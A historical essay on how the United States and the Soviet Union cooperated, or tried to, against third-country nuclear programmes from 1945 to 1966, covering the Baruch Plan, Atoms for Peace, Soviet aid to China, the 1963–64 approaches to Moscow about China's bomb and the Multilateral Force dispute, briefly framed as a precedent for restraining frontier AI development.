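# Cold War superpower cooperation against third-country nuclear weapons programmes

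## The bomb and the years of competitive sharing, 1945–1962

The United States and the Soviet Union spent the Cold War preparing to fight each other with nuclear weapons, but several times they also cooperated, or tried to, in keeping other countries from getting them. In 1963 American officials approached Moscow about China's nuclear programme. A few years later the two governments wrote a joint draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which five states keep nuclear weapons for the time being and all other members forgo them. In 1969 Soviet officials hinted at a strike on China, and in 1977 both powers pressed South Africa over a test site in the Kalahari desert. These episodes interest scholars because the two powers were enemies and some of the countries they wanted to restrain were their own allies. They could also be a precedent for the United States and China, which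 might one day want to stop third states from building frontier AI, the most capable AI models of the time.

The two superpowers were slow to cooperate. From 1953 until about 1959 they competed to hand out nuclear technology, and some of their later cooperation was an attempt to deal with the results.

### How a state makes a bomb, and what outsiders can see

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms split in a very fast chain reaction. Two materials can be used, and the first is uranium-235, which makes up less than one per cent of mined uranium. A state has to separate it from the much more common uranium-238, usually after turning the uranium into a gas, to produce "enriched" uranium with a high share of uranium-235. In the 1950s this took enormous plants.

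Plutonium, the other material, barely exists in nature. A reactor makes it from uranium-238 as it runs, and a chemical plant then dissolves the used fuel and extracts the plutonium, a step called reprocessing. All ordinary uranium-fuelled reactors make some plutonium, including those that generate electricity or train students, so civil help is hard to separate from military help. A country that receives civil help still has a lot to do before it can build a weapon. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, a history of Soviet nuclear aid to China, estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union each needed five to seven years to get from peaceful atomic research to a weapon.

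The two materials lead to different bombs. Fischer, in the *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), describes the Hiroshima bomb as a kind of gun that fired one piece of enriched uranium into another. Its designers were so sure it would work that they never tested it. In the Nagasaki bomb, explosives had to crush a ball of plutonium from all sides at the same instant, and its makers first tested the design in the New Mexico desert. A state with plutonium therefore has a strong reason to test, while a state with enriched uranium can skip the test if it accepts a cruder weapon. South Africa later built six gun-type devices.

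A test site is hard to hide. It needs empty country, new roads, a tower or a deep shaft, and cables running to instrument bunkers. Aircraft or satellites can photograph all of this months before a test. Atomic Archive's *Chinese Becomes A Nuclear Nation* records that China set off its first device on a tower at Lop Nur, in the far west of the country. A test shaft is also much harder to explain innocently than a reactor or an enrichment plant. But these signs appear late, when the government probably already has its fissile material or expects it soon.

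Safeguards are meant to give earlier warning. They are the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. To detect missing material, inspectors compare a plant's records with the uranium and plutonium they find, count fuel rods and seal containers. In the early decades they could inspect only where a state or its supplier had agreed to let them, so a government could run an uninspected plant nearby. The idea predates the agency, and Fischer (2007), in *Nuclear Safeguards*, traces it to November 1945, when the American, British and Canadian leaders offered to exchange scientific literature once acceptable safeguards existed.

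### Forms of cooperation between rivals

Two rivals that both want to stop a third country from getting nuclear weapons can cooperate in several ways. The table lists these in rising order of commitment, meaning roughly how much a government stands to lose if its partner cheats or the effort goes wrong.

| Form | What the two powers do | What each one risks |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing intelligence | One tells the other what it has found, for instance a test site | Revealing how much its satellites and agents can see |
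| Parallel demarches | Each makes its own formal protest or warning to the third country, at about the same time | Friction with the third country |
| Common export rules | Both withhold the same equipment and material, or sell it only under safeguards | Lost sales and influence if the other keeps selling |
| Joint treaty | Both accept one text and press their allies to sign it | Quarrels with allies whose options the treaty closes off |
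| Standing aside | One attacks the programme, and the other lets it happen | Lasting hostility from the state under attack, and a war that may spread |
| Joint force | Both attack, or prepare to attack, together | Full responsibility for the war, and dependence on an enemy in the middle of it |

The order is approximate because much depends on whether the third country is a client of either superpower, meaning a weaker state that relies on a great power (its patron) for protection, arms or technology. A patron may find it more painful to send even a stern note to its own client than to agree to a treaty aimed at all countries.

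### The plan of 1946 and the policy of denial

Fischer points out that from 1945 to 1948 both powers' declared aim was to abolish nuclear weapons altogether, and stopping their spread was not yet a separate goal. In March 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, proposed an international authority that would own or run every dangerous nuclear activity in the world. The committee did not think inspection alone would be enough if national governments kept their own programmes, but the NPT was later based on the assumption that it would be.

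Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's negotiator, took the plan to a new United Nations commission on 14 June. In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) offered to stop making bombs and dispose of the existing ones, but only after the control system was working. He also wanted fixed penalties for violators, which the great powers could not veto. Adding enforcement was his one major change to the committee's scheme, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*; Acheson and Lilienthal had deliberately left it out to avoid suggesting mistrust of Moscow.

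Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with the same steps in reverse. All states would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy any they had within three months, and only then discuss controls. The veto would stay. Each plan left the other side exposed, since Baruch's let the United States keep its bombs while an international body took charge of Soviet uranium. Gromyko's required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

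The commission adopted Baruch's principles at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The vote made no difference because Moscow could block the plan in the Security Council. Better drafting would probably not have saved the plan. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, Stalin approved adding international inspection to the Soviet proposals in November 1946, after a scientific adviser warned that Moscow looked hostile to any verification. But Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

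As talks continued, the Soviet Union proposed a system of national reporting and inspection in June 1947. Fischer finds it similar to the NPT's system, except that it would also have covered the two superpowers. The United States and its allies called it inadequate. Twenty years later, the American and Soviet governments agreed on a similar system that did not cover either of them.

American policy had meanwhile turned to denying other countries nuclear knowledge and materials. The McMahon Act of 1946 forbade the exchange of atomic information with other countries, even for industrial use, until effective safeguards existed. The United States, with Britain and Canada, also bought almost all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc. The delay was shorter than officials expected. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, had assumed that the Soviet Union might need as long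 as twenty years, but it tested a bomb in 1949. Britain followed in 1952.

### Atoms for Peace and the bidding for followers

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations General Assembly that the time for nuclear secrecy had passed. In the speech, which gave the Atoms for Peace programme its name, he proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and fissile material to a "bank" run by a new international agency, which would lend it for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation.

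In *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*, Colgan and Miller (2019) argue that the United States began sharing nuclear technology, after guarding it for seven years, because the superpowers were competing for followers. They treat each bloc as a hierarchy, with a leading state and weaker states below it, and describe three ways in which one hierarchy can affect another internally. In "competitive shaming", one leader embarrasses the other in front of its followers. In "outbidding", a leader offers followers more than its rival does. In "inter-hierarchy cooperation", the two leaders agree on limits that protect their own positions. Colgan and Miller argue that Soviet shaming produced Atoms for Peace, that Moscow replied with its own sharing programme, and that the two superpowers then built the IAEA together because the sharing had begun to threaten them both.

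The record supports the first step fairly well. The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, an internal 1956 paper, credits the speech with helping to counter the "considerable success" of the Soviet campaign to ban nuclear weapons. But this is a diplomat's list of what the speech achieved, and it also mentions a humanitarian wish and the hope of drawing material from weapons stocks. Fischer adds motives that have little to do with followers. Eisenhower feared a Soviet arsenal that could destroy a hundred industrial centres, and American companies feared losing reactor sales to the British and Canadians.

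The timing of the Soviet offers is consistent with competition between the superpowers. The General Assembly endorsed the creation of an international atomic energy agency on 4 December 1954, and on 17 January 1955 the Soviet government offered experimental reactors, accelerator designs and fissile material to China and several East European states. Competition explains the offer to China less well. Shen and Xia show that Nikita Khrushchev had already promised Mao Zedong a small research reactor in October 1954. They attribute the promise to the struggle over Stalin's succession, in which Khrushchev wanted Mao's backing. The United States did not recognise Mao's government and was not competing for its loyalty, so Khrushchev had no rival offer to match.

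Cooperation took longer, and the notes the two governments exchanged in 1954 show how it came about. Moscow at first refused to discuss an agency until Washington renounced the use of nuclear weapons. In April Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, also objected on technical grounds that power reactors make weapons material as a by-product, so spreading them would increase the world's supply. He had correctly described the proliferation problem. The Americans replied that safeguards could deal with it. In September Moscow said it would look at their ideas, and by the end of November it had dropped its precondition and accepted a joint study of diversion.

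The agency began work on 29 July 1957, according to EBSCO's *International Atomic Energy Agency Begins Operations*. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on little, and the University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History* calls the drafting of the agency's statute a remarkable act of cooperation. But developing countries feared that safeguards would divide the world into atomic "haves" and "have-nots", and the Soviet Union took their side. David Holloway's article *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2016) attributes Soviet membership to a wish for influence, scientific contacts and a check on American dominance of the field. The fuel bank, which was supposed to shrink both arsenals, came to nothing. According to Fischer's *Looking back*, Eisenhower had four main tasks in mind for the agency, and none looked likely to be achieved soon when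 it opened.

The third part of Colgan and Miller's argument is therefore the weakest for these years. Both powers could see the danger by 1954, and they built an agency that would later be useful against it. But Moscow opposed strict safeguards, which a government intent on limiting the spread of the bomb is unlikely to have done. Within three months of the agency's opening, Moscow also agreed to give China a bomb to copy.

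### Weapons for allies

By then each power was giving its allies more than civil reactors. In December 1957, two months after the first Soviet satellite had shaken European confidence in American protection, the NATO allies agreed to stock American nuclear warheads in Europe. Americans kept custody of the warheads, while allied crews manned many of the aircraft and missiles that would carry them in war. This was nuclear sharing, which is any arrangement that gives allies some part in holding, delivering or deciding on another state's nuclear weapons. In 1958 Congress loosened the McMahon Act so that the United States could pass weapons designs to an ally that had already made substantial progress, which in practice meant Britain. West Germany's part in the sharing worried Moscow most, and the worry grew in the 1960s with the American plan for a Multilateral Force, a NATO nuclear fleet with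 crews of mixed nationality.

The Soviet Union went further with China. Shen and Xia count six agreements between the two countries on nuclear science and industry. Those before 1957 were nominally peaceful, and Soviet documents avoided any mention of weapons. Chinese leaders saw a military use in them from the start. In January 1955, two days before the Soviet offer of reactors became public, they approved a weapons programme at a meeting that Mao addressed.

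In the decisive agreement, of 15 October 1957, the Soviet Union promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, the uranium gas needed to start the enrichment plant, and missiles. Shen and Xia believe that Khrushchev was rewarding Mao for his political support. In June a group of senior colleagues had tried to remove Khrushchev. On 5 July he sent an envoy, who won Mao's support, and on 22 July Moscow told the Chinese that it would help with the new weapons. No document records such a bargain, but it is hard to explain otherwise why the Soviets agreed so quickly after a year of evasion.

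Even then, Moscow limited what it shared. Soviet lecturers could describe only a 1951 bomb design, and Moscow did not give the Chinese its most advanced enrichment technology, in particular the barrier that separates the two forms of uranium. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of the Chinese programme, concluded that the Soviets meant to stay well ahead.

The partnership broke down over Taiwan. In the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the rival Chinese government on Taiwan, without warning Moscow. The United States backed Taiwan, so Khrushchev faced a nuclear crisis that his ally had started. China then obtained an unexploded American missile and stalled for months before giving it to Soviet engineers, who found that a key part was missing. Meanwhile, the model bomb sat under guard in sealed railway wagons, and Soviet officials told the Chinese that China's storeroom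 was not secure enough.

The refusal came in the *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959), dated 20 June, which gave the Geneva talks on a nuclear test ban as the reason. If the West learned of the gift, it might wreck the negotiations, and if the powers did sign a ban, a Chinese test would give the West grounds to abandon it. The delay would last about two years. Shen and Xia think that anger over Jinmen and the missile mattered more than Geneva, and the drawn-out dealings over the storeroom support their view. Still, the excuse was plausible, and it meant Moscow was telling its ally China that a Chinese bomb stood in the way of an agreement with their common enemy.

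The letter ended only part of the Soviet help. In it, the Soviet Union promised that its experts would continue building up China's nuclear industry, including plants to produce fissile material, the harder part of making a bomb. That help lasted another year. By 23 August 1960 every Soviet nuclear specialist had gone home, many taking blueprints with them. Nine of the thirty nuclear projects the Soviet Union had promised were complete.

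### What France and China had taught by 1962

China carried on alone and gave its first bomb the code name 596, after the year and month of the letter. A Soviet embassy official in Beijing, quoted by Shen and Xia, later called the refusal a "blunder" because it came too late to stop the programme and deprived Moscow of its leverage. The loss soon showed in Beijing's position on nuclear testing. The Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations* notes that Beijing publicly backed a Soviet proposal for a pause in testing in December 1957, while it was receiving Soviet aid, but attacked a similar Soviet initiative in October 1960, after the aid had stopped.

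The United States had similar but milder trouble with France, which tested a bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960 without American help on the weapon. President Charles de Gaulle had already withdrawn the French Mediterranean fleet from NATO command in 1959, and he refused to allow American warheads on French soil unless France controlled them. The quarrel with NATO came before the bomb, so the bomb did not cause France's independence, but it helped France maintain it. American officials also learned from the test that refusing to help an ally was not enough to stop it from building a bomb.

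Scholars disagree about how much these two cases explain. According to Maddux and Macdonald (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman trace the later American and Soviet collusion (rivals agreeing, openly or tacitly, to enforce limits on others) to France's policy in NATO and the Sino-Soviet conflict. The historian Leopoldo Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fear of a nuclear West Germany. In 1962 China was still building its bomb, although the Soviet Union had withdrawn all the aid it could and the United States had never supplied any.

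## American approaches to Moscow about China's nuclear programme, 1963–1964

Neither superpower had any aid left to withdraw or another easy way to slow China's nuclear programme, and President Kennedy wondered whether they could do it together. He raised the Chinese bomb with Khrushchev at their Vienna summit in June 1961, but Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials tried again in May 1963, July 1963 and September 1964, and got much the same response. Burr and Richelson (2000) give the fullest account in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, working mainly from American files. Soviet motives are harder to establish, because most of the evidence is what Soviet officials chose to tell Americans.

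### What American intelligence knew

American officials knew that China wanted a bomb, but for years they had little idea how it was making one. In December 1960 CIA analysts guessed from fragmentary evidence that the first test would come in 1963. The United States then obtained more photographs, both from U-2 spy planes that pilots from Taiwan flew over the mainland and from the first American reconnaissance satellites, code-named CORONA, which completed 24 missions between January 1961 and June 1963. A CORONA satellite photographed Lop Nur in December 1961, but nobody in Washington recognised it as a future test site.

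The analysts' main mistake was to assume that the first Chinese bomb would use plutonium. In March 1963 a U-2 photographed a heavily guarded complex at Baotou, in northern China. It resembled a French plutonium plant, so they concluded that it held a plutonium reactor, but it made uranium compounds and fuel parts. The more important site was an enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which U-2s had also photographed. Officials at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) thought it had room for about 1,800 of the 4,000 stages that weapons-grade uranium required, but the plant was within months of producing enough for a bomb.

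An American estimate of July 1963 put China's first test in early 1964 at the soonest, and in late 1964 or 1965 if the programme met normal difficulties. The timing was about right, but the analysts had based it on plutonium that China did not have. This error could have misdirected an attack, because Baotou was repeatedly proposed as a target and a raid there would have left the enrichment plant standing.

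### A test ban aimed at China

On 10 January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, told CIA director John McCone that Cuba and the Chinese nuclear programme were the two issues foremost in the president's mind. Twelve days later Kennedy told the National Security Council that the main purpose of the test ban talks with Moscow was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb. He expected China to be America's chief antagonist from the late 1960s on.

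China took no part in the talks that produced the Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, and had no intention of signing it. The treaty forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allows them underground. American officials believed that no country could build its first nuclear weapon without testing in the atmosphere, so a non-nuclear country that signed would in practice be giving up the bomb. The superpowers would have grounds to put pressure on any country that refused, because it would be defying a rule they both supported.

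In a letter to Kennedy on 23 January 1963, Averell Harriman, a veteran diplomat who had negotiated with Stalin during the war, proposed an understanding with Moscow on both Germany and China, built on a test ban and a non-proliferation agreement. He included Germany because Moscow dreaded a nuclear West Germany. Harriman argued that the United States and the Soviet Union could then make China stop its nuclear programme, if necessary by threatening to destroy its facilities. The letter is among the documents that Burr and Richelson (2001) collected in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*.

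In February the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how to persuade or coerce China into signing a test ban. The options in their reply of 29 April ranged from diplomacy and propaganda, through sabotage, a naval blockade, an invasion by Taiwan's forces, a South Korean invasion of North Korea and conventional bombing, to the use of one tactical nuclear weapon on a chosen target. General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, advised against open force because China might sign under duress and then cheat, and an American attack would probably bring retaliation. He thought Soviet cooperation would greatly improve the odds and might make the Chinese give in quickly, but the chiefs doubted that Moscow would be interested.

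Bundy tested this on 17 May over lunch with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, by suggesting a private exchange of views on the Chinese programme. Dobrynin would not discuss the programme and turned the conversation to the Multilateral Force (MLF), the planned NATO nuclear fleet, which he said did not make it easier for Moscow to deal with China's nuclear ambitions. Bundy replied that the fleet would restrain West Germany by tying it more closely to NATO.

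Some American officials concluded that Moscow would not help without concessions on the MLF. Arthur Barber, a Pentagon official, wrote a paper on "aborting" the Chinese programme in joint steps, from political persuasion led by Moscow to American and Soviet air strikes. He thought Moscow would never agree unless Washington dropped the MLF or changed it substantially. William Foster, the director of ACDA, told a historian in August 1964, after Kennedy's death, that Kennedy had been willing to make that trade. The record of a cabinet meeting held a few weeks before the Moscow talks partly supports this claim. Kennedy raised the possibility of giving up the MLF as part of a non-proliferation agreement, and Bundy called it a bargaining point. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, objected that the allies were too deeply involved, and Kennedy let the matter drop. Kennedy was evidently willing to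 consider the trade, but the minutes do not establish that he would have made it.

At a White House meeting on 21 June, Kennedy asked how to handle China in the coming talks. Foster answered that if the United States could get together with the Soviet Union, the Chinese could be handled "even if it required an accidental drop on their facilities". Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded the remark in his journal. The State Department left the quoted phrase out when it published the entry. The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that collects declassified records, drew attention to the phrase after the Department of Energy released the full text. Foster presumably meant a bombing, though it is hard to see how anyone could have passed off a bomb deep in the Chinese interior as an accident. Foster also recalled Kennedy wondering whether an "anonymous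 airplane", American or Soviet, could destroy the Chinese plants.

### Harriman in Moscow, July 1963

In a message of 15 July, Kennedy told Harriman, his choice to negotiate the test ban, to stress to Khrushchev that even a small Chinese nuclear force could be dangerous to everyone. Harriman was also to find out what Khrushchev thought about "limiting or preventing Chinese nuclear development", and whether he was willing to act himself or to accept American action.

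Harriman and Khrushchev met that afternoon for more than three hours. Harriman's own account, in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, shows how little he got from Khrushchev. When he asked about China, Khrushchev looked around the table, asked where China was, and suggested that Harriman go to Beijing if he could get a visa. Harriman later said he would like to discuss, before he went home, what would happen when China exploded its bomb. Khrushchev saw no use in discussing what might happen somewhere. He said that exploding a bomb was different from producing weapons, and that so far only the United States and the Soviet Union had been able to accumulate them. Harriman did not propose any action, and it would have been strange to do so with fifteen people in the room, including a British minister, Lord Hailsham, and Andrei Gromyko, now the Soviet foreign minister.

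In telegram 195 (*Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*), Harriman reported that he had pressed the subject of China whenever he could, without success. He now wanted to play down the spread of nuclear weapons as a topic, because the Soviets would probably bring up the MLF and he would have to retreat. This is further evidence against Foster's strongest claim, since a negotiator with permission to trade away the MLF would not have needed to avoid it.

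Harriman had also begun to suspect that Khrushchev wanted the test ban to help him in his fight with Beijing. Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of the party newspaper *Pravda*, had told Harriman that "all 130 countries" should join the treaty. The poorer countries, especially in Africa, would then put heavy pressure on China, which was competing with Moscow for their support. Harriman at first called this theory too nebulous to act on, but he was sure of it by telegram 277, a later *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. He wrote that the Soviet negotiators wanted the pressure to seem to come from other countries, and had even insisted that the treaty's withdrawal clause leave out words that would look like direct Soviet pressure on China.

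Khrushchev gave his fullest answer on 26 July, the day after the negotiators initialled the treaty, and Harriman reported it in a telegram of 27 July. Khrushchev played down the quarrel with Beijing and denied that a nuclear China could threaten the Soviet Union. If anything, he said, a bomb would make the Chinese more restrained, because those without nuclear weapons always shouted loudest. He also praised Kennedy's speech of 10 June, calling it the best by any president since Roosevelt, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the conversation.

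The Chinese government had already guessed Washington's aim. In a statement carried by the New Zealand Press Association on 22 July, its news agency said that the United States was wooing Moscow to stop China becoming a nuclear power. After the three governments signed the treaty on 5 August, China's ambassador in Warsaw complained to his American counterpart that the treaty would help the nuclear powers consolidate their monopoly (State Department, *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State*, 1963).

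### What Kennedy meant by "action"

Kennedy did not define the "action" he wanted Harriman to explore. Gordon Chang, the historian who first published the evidence in 1988, takes it to include joint military force, and Burr and Richelson agree. Also in 1988, Bundy insisted that the White House discussions had involved no serious planning or real intent. The historian Lawrence Freedman is closer to Bundy, arguing that Kennedy had no specific idea in mind and was not really pressing for a strike.

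There is good evidence that force was at least a possibility. By July Kennedy had received Harriman's letter about threatening the facilities and had heard Foster talk about an accidental drop, and the chiefs had listed air strikes among their options. An official who read the word "action" that month would probably have thought of bombing, but he could also have thought of something much milder, such as the joint note to Beijing with the Russians that the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had suggested to Kennedy in late June. Kennedy had agreed that they had to find some way of restraining the Chinese.

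Freedman seems right that there was no settled plan. The Pentagon asked for a plan of attack only on 31 July, after Harriman had reported Khrushchev's refusal, and nobody outside the military had yet analysed what a strike would achieve. Harriman therefore had no operation to offer, and Khrushchev could refuse without hearing a proposal. Kennedy probably wanted to know how far Khrushchev would go before deciding how far to go himself, which was a reasonable way to approach an enemy about attacking its ally.

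### Plans without Moscow

On 31 July, William Bundy, a senior Pentagon official and McGeorge Bundy's brother, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to plan a conventional attack that would do the most damage to the Chinese programme and delay it the longest. They delivered a plan in mid-December, but it required so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites. Nobody seems to have pursued the suggestion.

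Taiwan was a more willing partner than Moscow. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president and the head of its security services, came to Washington and asked for transport and technical help for a commando raid. McGeorge Bundy was interested but wanted careful study, and he warned against anything that might start a major war or push Beijing and Moscow back together. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou without being shot down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 landing in Cuba, which he said had been based more on hope than on a realistic appraisal. Chiang answered that the CIA thought the raid feasible. He and McCone agreed to set up a joint planning group, but no details of its work have emerged. In November the chiefs had a paper on unconventional warfare against the programme on their agenda.

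In September 1961 George McGhee, a State Department official, proposed reducing the effect of a Chinese bomb by encouraging India, perhaps with American help, to test its own first. Rusk refused, writing that helping one more country to get nuclear weapons would start the United States "down a jungle path from which I see no exit".

### Robert Johnson's case against a strike

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's Policy Planning Council, finished his main study of a nuclear China in October 1963, after working on it with officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and ACDA. He argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance in Asia for the foreseeable future. China would risk destruction if it used a bomb first, because American weapons could reach China but Chinese weapons could not reach the United States. Johnson thought Beijing wanted the weapon mainly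 to deter an attack on its own territory. He saw a greater political danger, because China's neighbours might lose confidence in American protection and try to come to terms with Beijing. To prevent this, he argued, Washington needed to reassure them and keep enough conventional forces in the region.

In his second study, of April 1964, Johnson considered four ways to attack the nuclear sites. An open American air attack would need a great many flights to destroy the sites completely. Taiwan could not carry out an air attack alone, and the United States could not convincingly hide its help. There were no agents inside China to sabotage the plants. A team of about a hundred men parachuted in from Taiwan could do great damage but would not destroy a site completely.

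Johnson accepted that a successful attack would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb, and perhaps Japan's. But American intelligence might not have found all the targets, and China would probably rebuild within four or five years, this time underground and with better air defences. It might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. An unprovoked attack would be easier to defend abroad if China had broken a worldwide arms control treaty, but China would probably test its bomb before the powers could negotiate one. Johnson thought Moscow was highly unlikely to go along. He preferred to keep a covert raid in reserve in case China openly attacked a neighbour.

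Bundy and a colleague complained in April 1964 that a summary of Johnson's first study "defused the issue too much", since the political effects of a Chinese bomb would be far greater. That December George Rathjens of ACDA argued that even a few Chinese weapons could make Washington more cautious, because the United States would suffer far more than China from losing two or three of its largest cities. He also thought Johnson had given too little weight to how a strike would affect other countries considering the bomb.

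The influence of Johnson's work is uncertain. Despite its title, The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) claims only that the studies may have contributed to the decision not to attack. Burr and Richelson found no sign that President Lyndon Johnson, who took office after Kennedy's assassination in November 1963, ever read the April study. He probably saw a short summary that Rusk sent him on 1 May, in which the planners advised against military action except as part of a response to major Chinese aggression. The president's decision four months later was very similar.

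### The decision of September 1964 and the Chinese test

In August 1964, satellite photographs of Lop Nur showed a tower and places for instruments. The CIA concluded the site could be ready within two months, but it did not expect a test before the end of the year because it still believed China was short of plutonium. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, disagreed because he doubted the Chinese would have put up the tower unless they were about to use it.

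On 15 September Rusk, McCone, Bundy and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, met to decide what to do. They preferred to let the test happen rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". If fighting with China broke out for some other reason, the United States might attack the nuclear sites. They also wanted to approach Moscow again about a joint warning against testing, or even an agreement to cooperate in a preventive strike. The president approved this the same day. He was running for re-election against Barry Goldwater as the candidate of peace and did not want a war with China over Vietnam, so he had strong reasons to avoid an attack, whatever he thought of a Chinese bomb.

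Rusk was supposed to speak to Dobrynin, but no American record of such a talk has survived. Bundy met the ambassador on 25 September. He had some reason to hope, because ten days earlier Khrushchev had threatened to defend the Soviet border with China by all available means, including modern weapons of annihilation. Dobrynin agreed that the split was deep and blamed it on Mao's "personal megalomania". But he seemed to take a Chinese bomb for granted, and said it had no importance against the Soviet Union or the United States. He said a test would have a psychological effect in Asia, but that this did not concern his government.

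The State Department then tried to lessen the surprise of a Chinese nuclear test by announcing on 29 September that one might take place soon. China tested a bomb on 16 October. Aircraft flying from Japan collected debris from the explosion, and Seaborg surprised the cabinet by reporting that the bomb had contained uranium-235. China had used the harder Nagasaki design, but with enriched uranium in place of plutonium. In Taiwan, Chiang Kai-shek demanded an attack on the mainland's nuclear sites. President Johnson instead set up a committee on proliferation under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary. In January 1965 it recommended an international treaty and did not propose a strike.

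### Why Moscow refused

In May 1963, Dobrynin cited the MLF, the proposed NATO nuclear fleet, as the reason Moscow would not discuss China. This explanation cannot be ruled out completely, because the Americans never offered to give up the fleet. But Khrushchev and Dobrynin relied on other arguments in their later refusals, and the MLF seems to have been more of an obstacle to a non-proliferation treaty than to a conversation about China. Thomas Hughes, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, explained why in *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability* (Hughes, 1963). Moscow had publicly justified withholding the bomb from China as a way of keeping it from West Germany, so it could hardly accept a NATO arrangement that gave the Germans a share in nuclear weapons.

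France came up repeatedly in the July talks. Burr and Richelson write that Khrushchev could not agree to isolate Beijing while Paris rejected the test ban, but French opposition seems to have been more a tactical problem than a reason to refuse. Khrushchev told Harriman on the first day that the treaty did not depend on France joining. If Harriman read him correctly, he wanted France to sign so that China would be alone in refusing.

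Khrushchev and Dobrynin also said that a Chinese bomb did not matter much, and they may have partly believed it. Hughes reports that in private talks in July 1963 Khrushchev doubted whether China would test within a year or two, and thought that only the superpowers had the industry to build a real arsenal. But he became evasive when someone asked whether China might aim its weapons at the Soviet Union. He also urged the United States to leave Taiwan, recognise Beijing and let it into the United Nations before it had the bomb, which suggests that the prospect worried him. A belief that the test was far off cannot explain the refusal of September 1964, because two weeks before he met Bundy, Dobrynin himself had told an American diplomat that China could test "any time now".

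The best-supported explanation is that Khrushchev was competing with Mao for the leadership of world communism and could not risk being caught plotting with Washington against a communist state. A Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping broke off bitter talks in Moscow around the time of Harriman's visit. On 14 July the Soviet party published a long attack on Chinese views of nuclear war. Walter Clemens, in an MIT study of the dispute, quotes its statement that the atomic bomb "does not adhere to the class principle". Beijing had also sent Moscow three protests since September 1962 against any Soviet-American treaty that would deny China nuclear weapons. Khrushchev could defend a test ban as a step towards peace, and he accepted the consequences of signing one. A secret plan to bomb China, if leaked, would have ruined his standing with other communist parties. When Harriman sided with the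 Soviet view of nuclear war against the Chinese one, Khrushchev joked that Harriman wanted to get him expelled from the party, since people could say that a capitalist supported his views.

This also fits Soviet behaviour after July. In October 1963 Gromyko told Kennedy that a non-proliferation agreement would make China's political situation "more difficult and delicate". He was willing to isolate China through a multilateral treaty, as long as Moscow did not have to threaten China directly.

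Hughes thought that Khrushchev was also waiting for Mao to die or lose power, after which the Soviet Union and China might reconcile. The evidence for this is weaker, but Khrushchev did tell Harriman that his "Chinese friends" would come to understand the Soviet position, and Dobrynin blamed the split on Mao personally. If the quarrel was really with Mao, an attack on China would have made it permanent. The two countries' 1950 defence treaty was also still in force when Bundy approached Dobrynin in September 1964, although Rusk had wondered early that year whether Moscow might cancel it, according to a record published by the State Department.

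Hughes did not expect Moscow to refuse forever. He thought it might consider force if China became aggressive enough, and its weapons advanced enough, to threaten the Soviet Union itself. By then, he thought, Moscow would probably have joined the United States in opposing China. Six years later, Soviet officials themselves hinted at a strike, and the Americans had to decide how to respond.

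## The Multilateral Force dispute, 1960–1966

Soviet diplomats tended to bring up West Germany when American officials tried to discuss China. West Germany had no nuclear weapons and had promised its allies in 1954 not to make any on its own soil. But the MLF, the planned NATO fleet, would have made it part-owner of some two hundred nuclear missiles. From 1962 the superpowers discussed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Both said they wanted one, but they could not agree on a text, mainly because of the MLF.

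### The ships, the missiles and the order to fire

The Eisenhower administration proposed the force to NATO in December 1960, a month before it left office. The choice of weapons changed several times. Alberque (2017), in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*, records that Kennedy and Macmillan were still considering bombers, submarines and tactical weapons in December 1962. Two months later Kennedy settled on surface ships. He had wanted submarines, but Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's nuclear propulsion programme, talked him out of letting foreign crews aboard them. Max Frankel wrote in a mock obituary of the project that the navy then discovered that surface ships were better (*New York Times*, December 1965, reproduced in NATO's 2018 document collection *Negotiations of Articles I and II the NPT*).

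Frankel describes a $5 billion fleet of 25 ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles, which the United States had built for submarines. According to The Press's *Details Of Nuclear Force Proposals* (1963), the ships would probably be redesigned cargo vessels owned by NATO or by the countries taking part. West Germany offered to split 80 per cent of the cost equally with the United States, or about $2 billion each.

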